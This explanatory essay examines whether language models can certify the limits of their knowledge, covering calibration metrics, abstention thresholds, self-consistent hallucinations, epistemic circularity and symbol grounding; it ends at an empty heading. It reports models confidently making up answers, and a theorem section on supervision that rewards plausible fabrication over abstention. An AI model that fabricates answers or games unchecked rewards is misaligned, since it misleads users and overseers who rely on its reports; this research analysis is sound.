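# Whether language models can certify the limits of their own knowledge

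## What does it mean for a language model to certify the limits of its knowledge?

A large language model is a computer program that takes text as input and produces text as output. People use the models behind ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini to ask about subjects such as medicine, law, history and code. The answers are fluent and read much the same whether they are right or wrong. Developers and users would therefore like a model to answer when it has the knowledge and decline when it does not. Research on whether models can do this goes by several names, including calibration, abstention, uncertainty quantification and the study of "knowledge boundaries".

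In May 2025, Kalai, Nachum and colleagues asked DeepSeek-V3, an open model from a Chinese company, for Adam Tauman Kalai's birthday and told it to respond only if it knew (*Why Language Models Hallucinate*, 2025). In three attempts, it answered 3 July, 15 June and 1 January, all of which were wrong because Kalai's birthday is in the autumn. Each answer was a hallucination, a plausible statement, presented as fact, that is false or made up. The model could instead have given the right date or replied "I don't know", which researchers call abstention.

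In pretraining, developers adjust a language model's billions of numerical parameters, or weights, so that it gives high probability to each next token (often a fragment of a word) in a very large body of text, given the tokens before it. The probability of a whole passage is the product of these probabilities. This objective does not distinguish true continuations from likely ones. After the words "Adam Kalai was born on", for example, a model spreads its probability over dates even if the right date never appeared in its training text. Developers then train the model further with examples, human ratings and automatic scoring to turn it from a text predictor into an assistant. This later training is partly meant to reduce falsehoods.

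A language model stores the facts it retains from training in its weights, which have no entries to look up as a database does. It can also get facts from the prompt, the text it receives at the time of use. Ahdritz, Qin and colleagues (2024), in *Distinguishing the Knowable from the Unknowable with Language Models*, use the example of Vänern, a lake in Sweden. A model may be unsure which country Vänern is in, but it can copy the answer if the prompt includes a sentence placing the lake in Sweden. That sentence can come from the user or from software that searches the web first. A statement about what a model knows is therefore ambiguous unless it specifies whether it means the weights alone or the weights together with some supplied text.

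### Doubt, probability and certification

To certify the limits of its knowledge, a model must at least express doubt. *Calibration as a First-Class Criterion in LLM Evaluation* (Sanz-Guerrero and von der Wense, 2026) counts hedging and refusal among the ways models convey confidence, and notes that users actually read these signals. But expressing doubt is not enough. A model that hedges on every answer will hedge on all the wrong ones, but readers learn nothing from its hedging.

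It is harder to attach a probability to each answer and have the probabilities match how often the answers are right. The number can, for example, be the probability the model assigned to the words of its answer, or a figure it writes out, such as "80% sure". Another measure, which researchers call P(True), comes from showing the model its own answer, asking whether it is correct, and reading off the probability of the reply "True". These numbers can disagree for the same model and answer, so a finding about one does not carry over to the others.

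Certifying an answer means assuring the reader that it lies within what the model knows and can be relied on. This goes further than giving a probability of 70%, which leaves the reader to decide what to do. A certificate may also cover a whole kind of question, including answers the model has not yet given. The Alan Turing Institute's *Epistemic Uncertainty Quantification*, a guide to measuring what models know, describes a medical system whose developers map the conditions it diagnoses reliably and those that need a specialist. The guide acknowledges that nobody can draw such a map for all topics, that its boundaries may be unclear, and that it goes out of date whenever developers update the model.

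The set of questions on which a system's answers deserve reliance can be called its epistemic jurisdiction, though this is not an established term in AI research. Studies of science and law already use the phrase differently. Winickoff (2015), in *Epistemic Jurisdictions*, applied it to courts and regulators, and Winickoff and Mondou (2016), in *The problem of epistemic jurisdiction in global governance*, define it as "the power to produce or warrant technical knowledge" for a community, a subject or a territory. An institution can hold that power without deserving it, but for a language model the question is whether reliance is deserved. A closer idea from philosophy is Nathan Ballantyne's "epistemic trespassing", which Satta (2022), in *Epistemic Trespassing and Expert Witness Testimony*, explains as judging matters outside one's field of expertise. People can sometimes notice when a human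 expert does this, because training and past work usually show what the expert's field is, but a language model writes about any subject in the same manner. If the model itself states where its jurisdiction ends, trusting that statement assumes some of the reliability that was in doubt, which is an old problem of circularity.

### Calibration and discrimination

A weather forecaster is calibrated if it rains on about 30% of the days with a 30% forecast, on about 80% of the days with an 80% forecast, and so on. Likewise, a language model is calibrated if a fraction p of the answers it gives with confidence p are right. Calibration is a property of a set of answers, so it doesn't show which of them are right.

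Expected calibration error, or ECE, measures departures from it. The researcher sorts answers into bins by confidence, takes the gap in each bin between average confidence and the share of right answers, and averages the gaps, weighting each bin by its size:

ECE = Σ (answers in bin ÷ all answers) × |accuracy in bin − confidence in bin|

Zero is perfect, though the value depends somewhat on where the bins begin and end. The Brier score works answer by answer. With pᵢ for the confidence in answer i, and yᵢ equal to 1 if the answer is right and 0 if it is wrong, it is the mean squared difference:

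Brier score = (1/N) Σ (pᵢ − yᵢ)²

Lower is better here too.

Discrimination is the ability of confidence to separate right answers from wrong ones. It is commonly measured by AUC (or AUROC), the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve. *What LLM Forecasters Know but Don't Say* (2026) explains AUC in terms of bets. Each bet pairs a right answer with a wrong one, both drawn at random, and wins if the right answer has the higher confidence. AUC is the share of bets that win, with ties counting half, so 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect.

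A model can have perfect calibration and no discrimination. If it gets 70 of 100 questions right and gives every answer 70% confidence, its confidence matches its accuracy but can't be used to identify the 30 wrong answers. Both *On the Pitfalls of Verbalized Confidence Priors for Calibrating Large Reasoning Models* (2026) and *CALIBER* (2026) use this kind of constant confidence to show why ECE can mislead on its own. The table compares this model with two other hypothetical models that also get 70 questions right.

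| Confidence attached to the 100 answers | ECE | AUC | Brier score |
|---|---|---|---|
| 70% on every answer | 0 | 0.50 | 0.21 |
| 95% on the 70 right answers, 85% on the 30 wrong ones | 0.29 | 1.00 | 0.22 |
| 90% on 60 answers (54 right), 40% on the other 40 (16 right) | 0 | 0.79 | 0.15 |

The model in the middle row is badly overconfident, but its confidence sorts right from wrong without a single slip. Its Brier score is almost the same as that of the model with no discrimination at all, because the Brier score mixes the two properties and a single value cannot show which of them is lacking. (It does have the merit that, in expectation, only the true frequencies minimise it.)

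Sanz-Guerrero and von der Wense regard discrimination as less useful than calibration in deployment, since a model can rank its answers well even when its confidence scores are meaningless as numbers. For marking off what a model does not know, discrimination seems to matter more, because poor calibration can be repaired. In *Can Language Models Learn When to Abstain?*, Terven, Córdova-Esparza and colleagues (2026) did so by fitting a curve that turns a model's raw scores into probabilities, using 500 questions whose answers they had already graded. This method requires someone to supply graded answers, and it cannot separate answers that all have the same score.

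Confidence in one response also differs from competence at a question. Models usually pick their words partly at random, so they can answer the same question correctly on one run and wrongly on the next. *On Calibration of Large Language Models* (Yang, Wu and colleagues, 2026) therefore separates response calibration, which compares confidence with the correctness of a single output, from capability calibration, which compares it with the share of outputs that would be correct over repeated runs. If a model gets a question right on 60% of runs and its confidence is 60%, its expected Brier score against single responses is 0.6 × 0.4² + 0.4 × 0.6² = 0.24. All of this error comes from the randomness of the output, so it falls to zero once Yang and colleagues' formula subtracts that variance. A claim about competence across a whole field is harder to support, because it must also hold for questions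 that nobody has tried yet.

### When an answer is worth giving

Suppose a correct answer earns 1 point, abstention earns 0 and an error costs L points. If the chance of being right is p, then answering has an expected score of p − (1 − p)L. This is above zero, and so better than abstaining, exactly when

p > L/(1 + L)

If an error loses as many points as a correct answer gains (L = 1), the model should answer when its chance of being right exceeds 50%. With L = 3 the threshold is 75%, and with L = 9 it is 90%. Most tests of language models use L = 0, so the model should answer whenever it has any chance of being right. Moon (2026), in *Abstention Is Not Threshold Compliance*, credits the rule to work by Chow in 1970.

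The right value of L depends on the use. Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations*, observe that a made-up expansion of an acronym does less harm than a made-up capacity limit for an elevator, and they propose writing the penalty into the question so the model can account for it. Without a stated penalty, a model's behaviour still implies one. *Causal Evidence that Language Models use Confidence to Drive Behavior* (2026) found that Gemma 27B, an open model from Google, was as likely to abstain as to answer when its confidence was about 39%. By the formula, that cut-off suits someone for whom an error does about 0.63 times as much harm as a correct answer does good, and few people asking about a drug dose would accept so low a penalty.

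Applied to the three models in the table, the rule shows what discrimination buys:

- With L = 1, the model that attaches 70% to everything answers all 100 questions and scores 70 − 30 = 40. The model that splits its answers between 90% and 40% answers only the 60 in which it has high confidence and scores 54 − 6 = 48.
- With L = 3, the constant model has to abstain throughout and scores 0. The split model still answers its 60 and scores 54 − 18 = 36.
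- The overconfident model, at L = 3, finds all its confidences above 75%, answers everything and scores 70 − 90 = −20, although its ranking is perfect.

All this takes p as given, but as Terven and colleagues point out, the scoring rule provides an incentive without ensuring that the model knows its true chance of success. Moon separates three requirements: abstention has to be an available reply, the model has to apply the threshold to a probability of being correct, and it needs a usable estimate of that probability. Each can fail separately. Adding a line that allowed only an answer or the words "I abstain" raised average abstention from 20% to 91% in 12 versions of small open models at a threshold of 75%. Yet with that line in place, moving the threshold from 50% to 90% changed abstention by less than one percentage point. The models were responding to the wording, so their abstention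 rate alone would have made them look cautious. Larger models do better on this point. The four frontier models that Kalai and colleagues tested in the 2026 paper abstained more as the stated penalty rose, though at L = 3 and L = 9 they would still have scored higher by never answering.

### Missing knowledge and unsettled questions

A low probability on a word can mean that the model lacks knowledge or that several words would fit. Ahdritz and colleagues imagine a model that writes "Vänern is the largest lake in the country of Finland" with a probability of 5% on "Finland". That is a warning sign, because only one country is right and the model did not name it. If the same model writes "Sweden has beautiful lakes" with 5% on "lakes", nothing is wrong. The other 95% may be on "landscapes", "cities" and "people", which are all fine. Researchers call uncertainty that comes from missing knowledge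 epistemic, and more training or a search could reduce it. They call uncertainty aleatoric when it comes from a question or situation that leaves more than one answer open.

To tell the two apart, Ahdritz and colleagues put a candidate answer into the prompt and asked for the same completion again. The model should shift its probability towards this hint if there is only one right answer, but keep it spread out if many answers would do. On LLaMA models, the test separated the two cases with an AUC of about 0.70, against 0.55 for measuring how spread out the original probabilities were. It failed on Pythia models, which tended to repeat the hint whatever the question. The distinction is therefore partly detectable in a model's behaviour, but not reliably.

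Many real questions do not fall cleanly on either side. In November 2025 Kalai and colleagues asked three popular chatbots what "PGGB" stands for and received three different wrong expansions. Missing knowledge was part of the problem, but an acronym can also have several meanings, so asking for context would have been a good reply. Another example, from *Calibrated Enough to Know, Not Calibrated to Act* (2026), is whether a fair die that has been rolled and covered shows at least 6. The answer is already fixed, but no training text contains it. A model can be perfectly calibrated by giving a probability of one in six, and also be certain that nothing in the question reveals the answer.

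Sanz-Guerrero and von der Wense recommend abstention for aleatoric uncertainty, and retrieval or further training for epistemic uncertainty. This rule is a little too simple. When a question has several good answers, the model should usually give one of them or ask a question back, rather than abstain. When the model doesn't know someone's unlisted birthday, the uncertainty is epistemic, but a search will not find the date. They are right, however, that the standard measures treat both kinds of uncertainty alike. A confidence of 50% on a coin toss and 50% on a half-remembered date enter the ECE as the same number. None of the measures above can be applied to questions with no settled answer, which may include some moral questions, because there is no agreed label of right or wrong to compare the confidence with.

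### Indecision and confident error

DeepSeek-V3 gave three different dates in three attempts at Kalai's birthday. Even someone who didn't know the correct date could have seen that something was wrong. This kind of inconsistency arises when a model's probability is spread over several possible answers, and it can be detected by sampling repeatedly or examining the model's internal scores.

If the model had answered 15 June every time, with high confidence, the date would have been just as wrong, but there would have been no spread to detect. Tan, Sun and colleagues (2025) studied such errors in *Too Consistent to Detect*. They drew 15 random samples for each question that a model had got wrong, and called the error self-consistent if every sample meant the same as the original answer. They then tested semantic entropy, which measures how far sampled answers differ in meaning. On errors that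 varied between samples, it separated wrong answers from right ones with an AUC of 0.82 to 0.92 across four models and two sets of questions. On self-consistent errors, its AUC was 0.36 to 0.54, which is about chance or worse. As Qwen and Llama models increased in size, the varying errors became much rarer, while the number of self-consistent errors held steady or rose slightly.

Classifiers can sometimes detect a model's confident errors from its internal activations. Tan and colleagues trained small classifiers on the models' activations, and these still detected self-consistent errors with an AUC of 0.75 to 0.86 when the test questions came from the same dataset as the training questions. But the classifiers learned from answers already marked right or wrong against a reference. They detect a pattern that accompanied errors on those questions, and only more marked answers can show whether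 it holds on others.

Indecision can also disappear for reasons unrelated to truth. In an illustration by Ahdritz and colleagues, a model divides its probability between Sweden and Norway as the home of Vänern, with 40% on each. Adding either country's name to the prompt raises that country's probability to 90%. The model is equally decided in both cases, but "Norway" is wrong because Vänern is in Sweden.

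*Epistemic Observability in Language Models* (2026) gives a short proof of a related limit. It considers a question that is answerable in one possible state of the world and unanswerable in another, and a model whose response depends only on the question, so its probabilities over responses are the same in both worlds. Honesty requires the model to give the correct answer with probability at least 1 − ε in the first world and to abstain with probability at least 1 − ε in the second, where ε is a small allowance for failure. One response cannot do both, so the two probabilities add up to at most 1. The model therefore cannot be honest in both worlds if ε is below one half, because the probabilities would have to add up to at least 2(1 − ε), which is more than 1. The proof does not cover a model with a search tool that returns different pages in the two worlds, because its response can then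 depend on more than the question.

The same reasoning applies to whether an answer is right. If someone changed an entry in a register of births that no training text had ever copied, the model's weights, its probabilities and the date it prints would stay the same, but that date would now be wrong instead of correct.

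## Can any source vouch for its own reliability?

When a model confirms a date of birth it has just given, the confirmation comes from the same weights as the date. The eighteenth-century philosopher Thomas Reid thought that using reason to prove that reason is reliable was as ridiculous as asking a man whether he is honest. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Epistemic Circularity* explains that the man will say yes whether he is honest or not.

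### Alston's circle

Alston (1986), in *Epistemic Circularity*, asked how anyone could show that sense perception is reliable. The simplest way is to examine its record. Someone believes there is a goldfinch outside the kitchen window, and a second person looks and sees it. If 97% of a large sample of such beliefs turn out true, perception seems reliable, but the second person also used perception to check them. A camera would not help, because somebody has to look at the photograph.

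In an ordinary circular argument, the conclusion appears among the premises. The premises here are only about goldfinches and trees, but someone who doubted perception would have no reason to accept them. Alston called this epistemic circularity. He called a source of belief "basic" if every otherwise good argument for its reliability uses premises from that source, and he thought it plausible that perception, memory, introspection and reasoning are basic.

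Alston thought that a good record of perception can give people a reason to believe perception is reliable, even though they must use perception to compile the record. Suppose people may believe that a tree is in front of them because it looks that way, as long as nothing counts against it, without first establishing that their eyesight is reliable. They are then entitled to the argument's premises before they have any view about its conclusion. They still can't use the argument to persuade someone who really doubts perception. They also can't reach what Alston called "full reflective assurance", which requires a further argument for every premise. Eventually one of those arguments would need the reliability of perception as a premise, which would make it circular in the ordinary way.

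In 1993 Alston admitted that this defence offers "a stone instead of bread". A crystal-ball gazer can also argue that if the ball is reliable, then its record, as read in the ball, shows that it is. People who ask whether a source is reliable want to tell trustworthy sources from untrustworthy ones, and this defence can be made for both.

### A test that always passes

In 2000 Jonathan Vogel described a driver, Roxanne, who trusts her car's fuel gauge. The gauge is reliable, but she doesn't know that. Titelbaum sets out her reasoning in *Tell Me You Love Me*. She sees that the gauge reads "F", so she believes that the tank is full. From these two beliefs she concludes that the gauge was right this time. After doing this on many days, she infers that the gauge is always right and is therefore reliable. Philosophers call this bootstrapping. Each step looks acceptable if a reliable process is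 enough to justify a belief, yet she has never checked the fuel level any other way.

*Bootstrapping, Defeasible Reasoning, and A Priori Justification* (Cohen, 2010) describes a man who has no idea whether his colour vision works. He looks at a card that looks red, concludes that it is red, and notes that his vision got it right. He does the same with every other card. If red things always looked green to him, he would pass just as easily. He could have predicted the result before he started, so getting it cannot confirm that his vision works. Cohen allows one exception. The colours might have seemed to flicker or change, and the fact that they did not is slight evidence that his eyesight is reliable.

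Titelbaum calls this a no-lose investigation. The investigator starts without good reason to believe a claim, but knows that the inquiry will produce no reason against it and will support it if it is true. In his example, a king wants to know whether a jester is a ladies' man. He orders the jester to tell true stories of his conquests if he is one, and to make up convincing stories if he isn't. The king will hear stories of conquests either way, so he should conclude nothing from them, even if every one is true.

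A language model that marks its own answers is in a slightly better position than Roxanne, because its second judgement can disagree with its first. It may give an answer and then assign a low P(True) when asked whether that answer is correct. Self-marking would probably have caught the three different birthdays that DeepSeek-V3 gave. But it tests whether a model is consistent, so a consistently wrong model can pass. When a model repeats an error in every sample, as with the errors that Tan and colleagues studied, its second judgement is likely to agree with its first.

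### People are in the circle too

People cannot check perception and memory without relying on them either, yet they still know a great deal. If they had to show that a source was reliable before relying on it, they would know nothing. To show that one source is reliable, they would need truths from another, which they would have to check against a third, and they would soon run out of sources. Philosophers call this the problem of the criterion. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy suggests that most philosophers, if they had to choose, would prefer a view that makes knowledge too easy to one that makes it impossible.

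If reliability is what matters, as in this reply, a model's answers can give people knowledge even if the model cannot prove its own reliability. A user can learn the boiling point of a solvent from a model that is in fact reliable about solvents, even if nobody has yet tested the model on them.

The user in this example benefits because the model is reliable, but an unreliable model could attach the same certificate to its answers, so the example does not show that a model can certify its own reliability. Users also have a reason for doubt already, since they know that language models sometimes state falsehoods with confidence. According to the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy, a circular argument cannot remove a doubt like that, because the doubt also covers the argument's premises.

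Alston was lenient towards perception because there seemed to be no other way of checking it. A language model, however, is not a basic source for its users, who can look up the birthday in a register or the boiling point in a handbook, just as Roxanne could use a dipstick. (An optician can likewise test one person's eyesight; only perception as a whole has no independent check.) A model without a search tool may have only its weights and the prompt to go on, but this is a reason for someone else to check it.

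### A coherent forecaster expects to be calibrated

A similar problem arises for probabilities. In *The Well-Calibrated Bayesian* (1982), Dawid considered a forecaster who starts with a probability for every possible course of events and updates it as events occur. The forecaster is coherent, meaning that the probabilities obey the laws of probability. Each day the forecaster gives a probability of rain for the next day, knowing how all the earlier forecasts turned out.

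Someone then picks out a set of days, using only what was known the day before. They might take every day on which the forecast was close to 30%. Among the selected days up to day k, let pₖ be the proportion on which it rained and πₖ the average forecast. Dawid proved that if the selection goes on for ever, then

pₖ − πₖ → 0 with probability 1,

where the probability is the forecaster's own. The proof works because each forecast is the forecaster's own expected value for the next outcome. Given everything that has happened so far, the forecaster expects the next error to be zero on average, and so expects the errors to cancel out over time. Nothing about the actual weather enters the proof. In a comment on the paper, Joseph Kadane pointed out that a person who is sure it will rain on all odd-numbered days and on no even-numbered ones is perfectly coherent. This person is also certain of being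 calibrated.

Suppose a forecaster gives each of 100 answers a 90% probability of being right, regardless of how the earlier ones turned out. By its own probabilities, it should get about 90 right, with a standard deviation of √(100 × 0.9 × 0.1) = 3. Suppose it gets only 60 right. Beforehand, it would have put the probability of doing that badly at about 3 in 10¹⁵, yet it is still committed to giving answer 101 a 90% probability. Dawid concludes that no run of bad results, however long, can lead such a forecaster to suspect its own calibration.

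A coherent forecaster need not be this stubborn, because it can allow from the start for other rates of success. In one of Dawid's examples, the forecast after r successes in n trials is (r + 1)/(n + 2), which begins at 50%. A version that begins at 90% is (r + 9)/(n + 10). After 60 right answers out of 100, it gives 69/110, or about 63%, which is close to the true rate. But this forecaster improves only if somebody tells it which answers were right. Without that feedback, it stays at 90%, like the stubborn one. Under the scoring rule with a penalty of L = 3, which calls for an answer whenever confidence exceeds 75%, both would then answer all 100 questions and score 60 − 120 = −60.

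A language model in use is usually in this second situation, because its weights stay the same from one question to the next and it seldom finds out whether its answer was right. Kadane and Lichtenstein (1982), in *A Subjectivist View of Calibration*, found that without feedback even a coherent forecaster expects to be calibrated only under further conditions. For example, suppose 100 answers all depend on one assumption, and the forecaster is 90% sure of it. The forecaster should give each answer 90%, but knows that the answers will be either all right or all wrong, so the proportion of right answers cannot be 90%. A model's answers may be linked in this way, such as when it learned a whole topic from one bad textbook.

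Dawid thought his theorem posed a dilemma for forecasters. Real forecasters are often poorly calibrated and sensibly doubt themselves, but a coherent forecaster cannot allow for this doubt or correct sequential forecasts for past miscalibration. He thought the dilemma would be harmless for "a constructed statistical system", such as a program for medical diagnosis, because people use a program tentatively and change or drop it when its predictions fail. A language model is such a system, but the safeguard depends on people comparing its predictions with what happened.

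### No scheme is calibrated against every sequence

Dawid doubted that anyone could build a coherent forecaster that would stay calibrated whatever happened, but he left the possibility open. Oakes (1985), in *Self-Calibrating Priors Do Not Exist*, proved in a single page that it is impossible. The proof works for any forecasting scheme by letting the actual probability of rain depend on the forecast. When the forecast probability is x, the actual probability is x + ½ if x is at most ½, and 1 − x if it is higher. After a forecast of 30% it rains with probability 80%, and after a forecast of 90% with probability 10%. The actual probability never equals x, so if the scheme keeps making the same forecast, the proportion of those days on which it rains will settle at a different value.

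Oakes rules out a guarantee of calibration that comes with the forecasting scheme itself, before anyone has checked what kind of world it is in. This does not make good calibration unlikely, since real weather does not depend on forecasts. Dawid noted that experienced weather forecasters do quite well.

Forecasters can avoid the result by choosing their forecasts partly at random. In *Asymptotic Calibration*, Foster and Vohra show that a suitable random method achieves calibration in the long run on any sequence of outcomes, which no method without randomness can guarantee. *Calibrated Probabilistic Forecasts for Arbitrary Sequences* extends this kind of guarantee to correcting existing forecasters. These methods adjust later forecasts to earlier outcomes, so they don't help with answers that nobody ever checks.

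### One question, two possible worlds

*Epistemic Observability in Language Models*, by Tony Mason and Vaastav Anand, contains two theorems about language models. The first, which has a short proof, is that a model whose response depends only on the question cannot be honest in both of two possible worlds. Honesty here means giving the correct answer if the question has one and abstaining if it has none.

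One example is a question about what Dr. Yamamoto's 2021 study concluded about mitochondrial decay. The model should state the conclusion if Yamamoto exists and published the study, and abstain if there is no such researcher.

The proof is sound, but it uses "honest" in a strange way. Suppose a model has never come across the study and replies "I don't know" in both worlds. By the proof's definition, the model is dishonest in the first world, because the question has an answer there and the model did not give it. Most people would call the reply honest. The theorem shows that a model that has only the question to go on cannot answer correctly in one world and abstain in the other, but it does not show that the model has to make something up.

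The assumption that the response depends only on the question also leaves out training. If Yamamoto had published the study, the paper and later papers citing it would probably have been in the training text. The model's weights would then differ between the two worlds, and its responses to the same question could differ too. If the allowance for failure, ε, is 0.1, the model must abstain at most 10% of the time in one world and at least 90% in the other. Training would have to shift its abstention rate on this question by at least 80 percentage points (in general, by at least 1 − 2ε). That seems possible for a famous study but unlikely for one mentioned on a single web page.

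The theorem applies in full when the training data would have been the same in both worlds. This is the case for a study that no page in the data mentions, an event after the model's knowledge cutoff (the date its training data ends), or a private fact such as what is in the next room. A model can still make a reasonable guess from what such questions are usually like, but it has no information that distinguishes this Yamamoto from an invented one.

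The same point applies to the remedy that Mason and Anand propose. They want developers to release a model's per-token entropy along with its text. This is a measure of how widely the model spreads its probability over possible next tokens:

H = −Σ p log p,

where the sum runs over all the tokens it could print next. Low entropy means that the model strongly favours a few tokens. But if the probabilities depend only on the question, so does the entropy, and it will be the same in both worlds. Entropy can help only when training has left some trace of the difference in the weights.

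### Supervisors who cannot afford to check

Mason and Anand accept that a model which reads retrieved documents could, in principle, answer in one world and abstain in the other. Their second theorem is about whether it could learn to. A supervisor rewards the model's responses, but has limited resources for checking each one. The supervisor always sees the question and the response, but sees whether the response is true only if those resources are enough to check it.

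Now suppose the model produces a plausible conclusion for the Yamamoto study, and checking it would cost too much in both worlds. The argument then runs as follows:

1. The supervisor sees exactly the same thing in both worlds.
2. The reward depends on what the supervisor sees, so it is the same too.
3. The expected change to the model's weights depends on the reward, so this is also the same.
4. The model therefore cannot learn to give the response in the world where it is true and abstain in the world where it is false.

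Mason and Anand add that supervisors tend to prefer a plausible answer to an abstention, which pushes the model towards making things up. More supervisors would not solve the problem if each saw only the previous one's verdict, just as Roxanne would gain nothing by asking a friend to read her notes aloud. They say this does not apply to a later judge who goes back to the original response or brings in new evidence.

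The paper's proofs were checked with Lean, a program that verifies mathematical arguments step by step, but for this theorem the Lean proof stops at the third step. The fourth step is an informal argument. It has a gap because the model reads different documents in the two worlds, and the same weights can give different responses to different inputs. A supervisor could check responses to a thousand easily verified questions about well-known studies, rewarding an answer when the retrieved documents contain the study and an abstention when they don't. The model might learn this as a general rule and apply it to Yamamoto, even though nobody ever checked a response about Yamamoto. The theorem doesn't account for this generalization from checkable questions to uncheckable ones, and only experiments can show how far it goes.

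The budget is another weak point. A supervisor who can't check every obscure citation may be able to check one in a hundred, chosen at random, and the rewards in the two worlds would then differ on average. Mason and Anand also limit their result to supervision of models already in use, and exclude human annotators who can take as long as they like over training examples. This is an odd restriction for a theorem about what a model can learn. The argument still supports the narrower claim that reward alone cannot teach a model to tell truth from invention on questions that nobody ever checks, unless it can learn the difference from questions that are checked.

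### Confidence and entropy in four small models

Mason and Anand also tested instruction-tuned versions of OLMo-3, Llama-3.1, Qwen3 and Mistral, each with 4 to 8 billion parameters, on the same 200 questions. Half had known answers. Of these, 80 were ordinary questions about geography, science, history and mathematics, and 20 were about true facts that sound unlikely, such as that wombats produce cube-shaped droppings. For the other 100, the only right response was to abstain or reject the question. These covered fictional people or papers, fictional historical events, made-up citations, and things the model could not know, such as future events, with 25 questions on each.

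The models' stated confidence had an AUC between 0.28 and 0.36, which is below chance, so taking it at face value is worse than ignoring it. In roughly two out of three pairs, the models reported higher confidence for the item that warranted less. By comparison, per-token entropy had a pooled AUC of 0.757.

The text in Mason and Anand's study carried some information about whether the model was making something up, so their results don't quite support their conclusion that it carries no reliable sign of this. The model's confidence had an AUC of 0.28, which becomes 0.72 if the reader treats high confidence as a warning. That is not far below the AUC for entropy. Response length had an AUC of 0.63. But nobody could have known to treat high confidence as a warning without first checking some answers.

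It is also not entirely clear what the models were confident about. The paper's abstract compares self-reported confidence with accuracy, but its appendix describes calculating each signal's AUC by whether the question was answerable. The models' overall accuracy before any checking was 75.8%, so they must have handled more than half of the unanswerable questions correctly, even if they got every answerable one right. A model that is very confident when it says a made-up syndrome does not exist has done well. If the AUC for self-reported confidence was based on answerability, such replies would have lowered it, and some of the apparent inversion may be justified confidence.

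Entropy has problems too. It was lower for invented citations than for real ones, because the models could produce a made-up author and year fluently but were less decisive about real references. A practised "I don't know" also has low entropy, so entropy can't distinguish it from a confident correct answer. The paper's captions are inconsistent about whether made-up answers generally have higher or lower entropy than true ones. Mason and Anand found that entropy separated answerable from unanswerable questions in five further models, the largest with 671 billion parameters, with AUCs from 0.65 to 0.88. But they don't report self-reported confidence for those models, so the striking result about confidence is based on only four small models.

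These signals could help people decide which answers to check. Checking a random 30% of the answers and correcting every error found would raise accuracy from 75.8% to about 83%. Choosing the answers by length raised it to 87.6%, and choosing them by entropy raised it to 90.2%. The best result, 91.8%, came from using entropy for most questions and, for citations, looking up whether the cited work existed.

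## Do language models have access to what makes sentences true?

Mason and Anand got their best results when they looked up citations in a catalogue, because its entries depend on which papers exist. A language model's output also depends on the world, but mostly through text that people wrote before its training ended. Some philosophers and computer scientists conclude that a model has no access to what makes its sentences true and therefore cannot know when it is wrong.

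"Access" can mean several things. Suppose a model prints "Canberra is the capital of Australia". It has access in the sense of reference if its word "Canberra" stands for the city. It has access in the sense of representation if something inside it corresponds to the way things are, such as Canberra's position between Sydney and Melbourne. It has access in the sense of checking if it can now get evidence that would probably be different if the claim were false.

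Someone in Oslo can talk about Canberra and may have an accurate mental map of it, but she needs a weather report to know whether it is raining there. Being able to refer to something and represent it accurately is therefore not enough to check claims about it. Checking also doesn't seem to require much reference or representation. A ten-line program can check whether a paper exists by querying a catalogue, though nobody thinks the program understands the word "paper".

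Certifying an answer depends on checking, because a system with a good map can refer to the right city and still give a wrong answer. A strong record on similar questions can substitute for checking the answer itself, but only if somebody checked the answers in that record.

### The dictionary and the octopus

Harnad (1990), in *The Symbol Grounding Problem*, asked how the symbols in a computer program could have meaning for the program itself, instead of a meaning "parasitic on the meanings in our heads". He compared the problem to learning Chinese from a Chinese–Chinese dictionary alone. Each entry explains unfamiliar shapes with other unfamiliar shapes, so the learner never finds out what any of them mean. Harnad proposed connecting some of the symbols to the senses. *How Is Meaning Grounded in Dictionary Definitions?* (2008) adds that a reader who has learned enough of the defining words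 in some other way can learn the rest from the dictionary.

The computational linguists Emily Bender and Alexander Koller gave the problem its best-known modern form in 2020. Coelho Mollo and Millière (2023), in *The Vector Grounding Problem*, retell their story of two English speakers stranded on neighbouring islands, who send each other messages through an undersea telegraph cable. A highly intelligent octopus that knows no English taps the cable and learns which signals tend to follow which. One day it cuts the cable and answers both castaways itself. Its replies may look sensible, but intuitively it means nothing by them, because it has never connected the signal for "coconut" with a coconut.

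Bender and Koller expected the octopus to fail when a castaway asked about something outside its experience, such as how to build a coconut catapult. Coelho Mollo and Millière point out that language models often answer such questions plausibly. The prediction now looks wrong, but plausible answers do not settle whether the octopus means anything by them, and the octopus still cannot see the beach. If one castaway asks how many coconuts are left on the other island, it can only guess from earlier messages.

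### Words with a history

Mandelkern and Linzen (2023), in *Do Language Models' Words Refer?*, argue that a word can refer even when the speaker knows almost nothing about what it stands for. They compare ants that happen to trace the words "Peano proved that arithmetic is incomplete" while crawling across sand with a student, Luke, who texts the same words after reading them in a very short article. The ants have said nothing, but Luke has said something about the mathematician Peano, even though it is false because Gödel proved the result.

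Their argument draws on externalism, a view of language that Saul Kripke and Hilary Putnam developed in the 1970s. On this view, a word's reference depends largely on its history in a community of speakers. Luke's "Peano" refers to Peano because his use of the name goes back, through the article and earlier writers, to Peano himself. Speakers can also defer to experts. Someone who cannot tell an elm from a beech still says something false when they call an elm a beech, because they use "beech" for the trees that experts call beeches.

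A model's training text has the same sort of history. If Luke can pick up a name from one sentence, perhaps a model can too, provided it counts as part of the community whose use of the name goes back to Peano. Mandelkern and Linzen are not convinced by the obvious objections to counting it as a member, but they don't claim to have settled the matter. They also note that Bender and Koller asked a slightly different question: whether a system trained on text can learn the link between words and things. A word may have that link even if the system has not learned it.

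Rhee (2026), in *Beyond Hooking Onto the World*, thinks that a chain of past uses isn't enough to explain how words refer. People judge whether a speaker is referring to Paris by what the speaker can do with the word, such as telling Paris in France from Paris in Texas, accepting corrections and carrying on a conversation. Rhee accepts that models have a derivative kind of reference, which they get from human language. But a model that can tell the two cities apart can still be wrong about the population of both.

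The externalist argument separates reference from knowledge. Luke's only substantial belief about Peano is false, and he could not tell Peano from Gödel, but the history of the name fixes its reference whether or not he knows that history. If his "Peano" did not refer, his message would not even be false. Reference likewise allows a model's sentences to be false, but it does not give the model a way to find out that they are.

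Putnam extends this point with his best-known example, Twin Earth, a planet just like Earth except that the liquid in its rivers and taps is a substance called XYZ instead of H₂O. Even before anyone on either planet knows the chemistry, people on Earth use "water" for H₂O and their counterparts use it for XYZ. Suppose XYZ contains no hydrogen, and one person on each planet guesses, "Water contains hydrogen." They have had matching experiences and feel equally sure, but only the one on Earth is right. The difference lies entirely outside them, as it did with the altered register of births.

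### Maps learned from text

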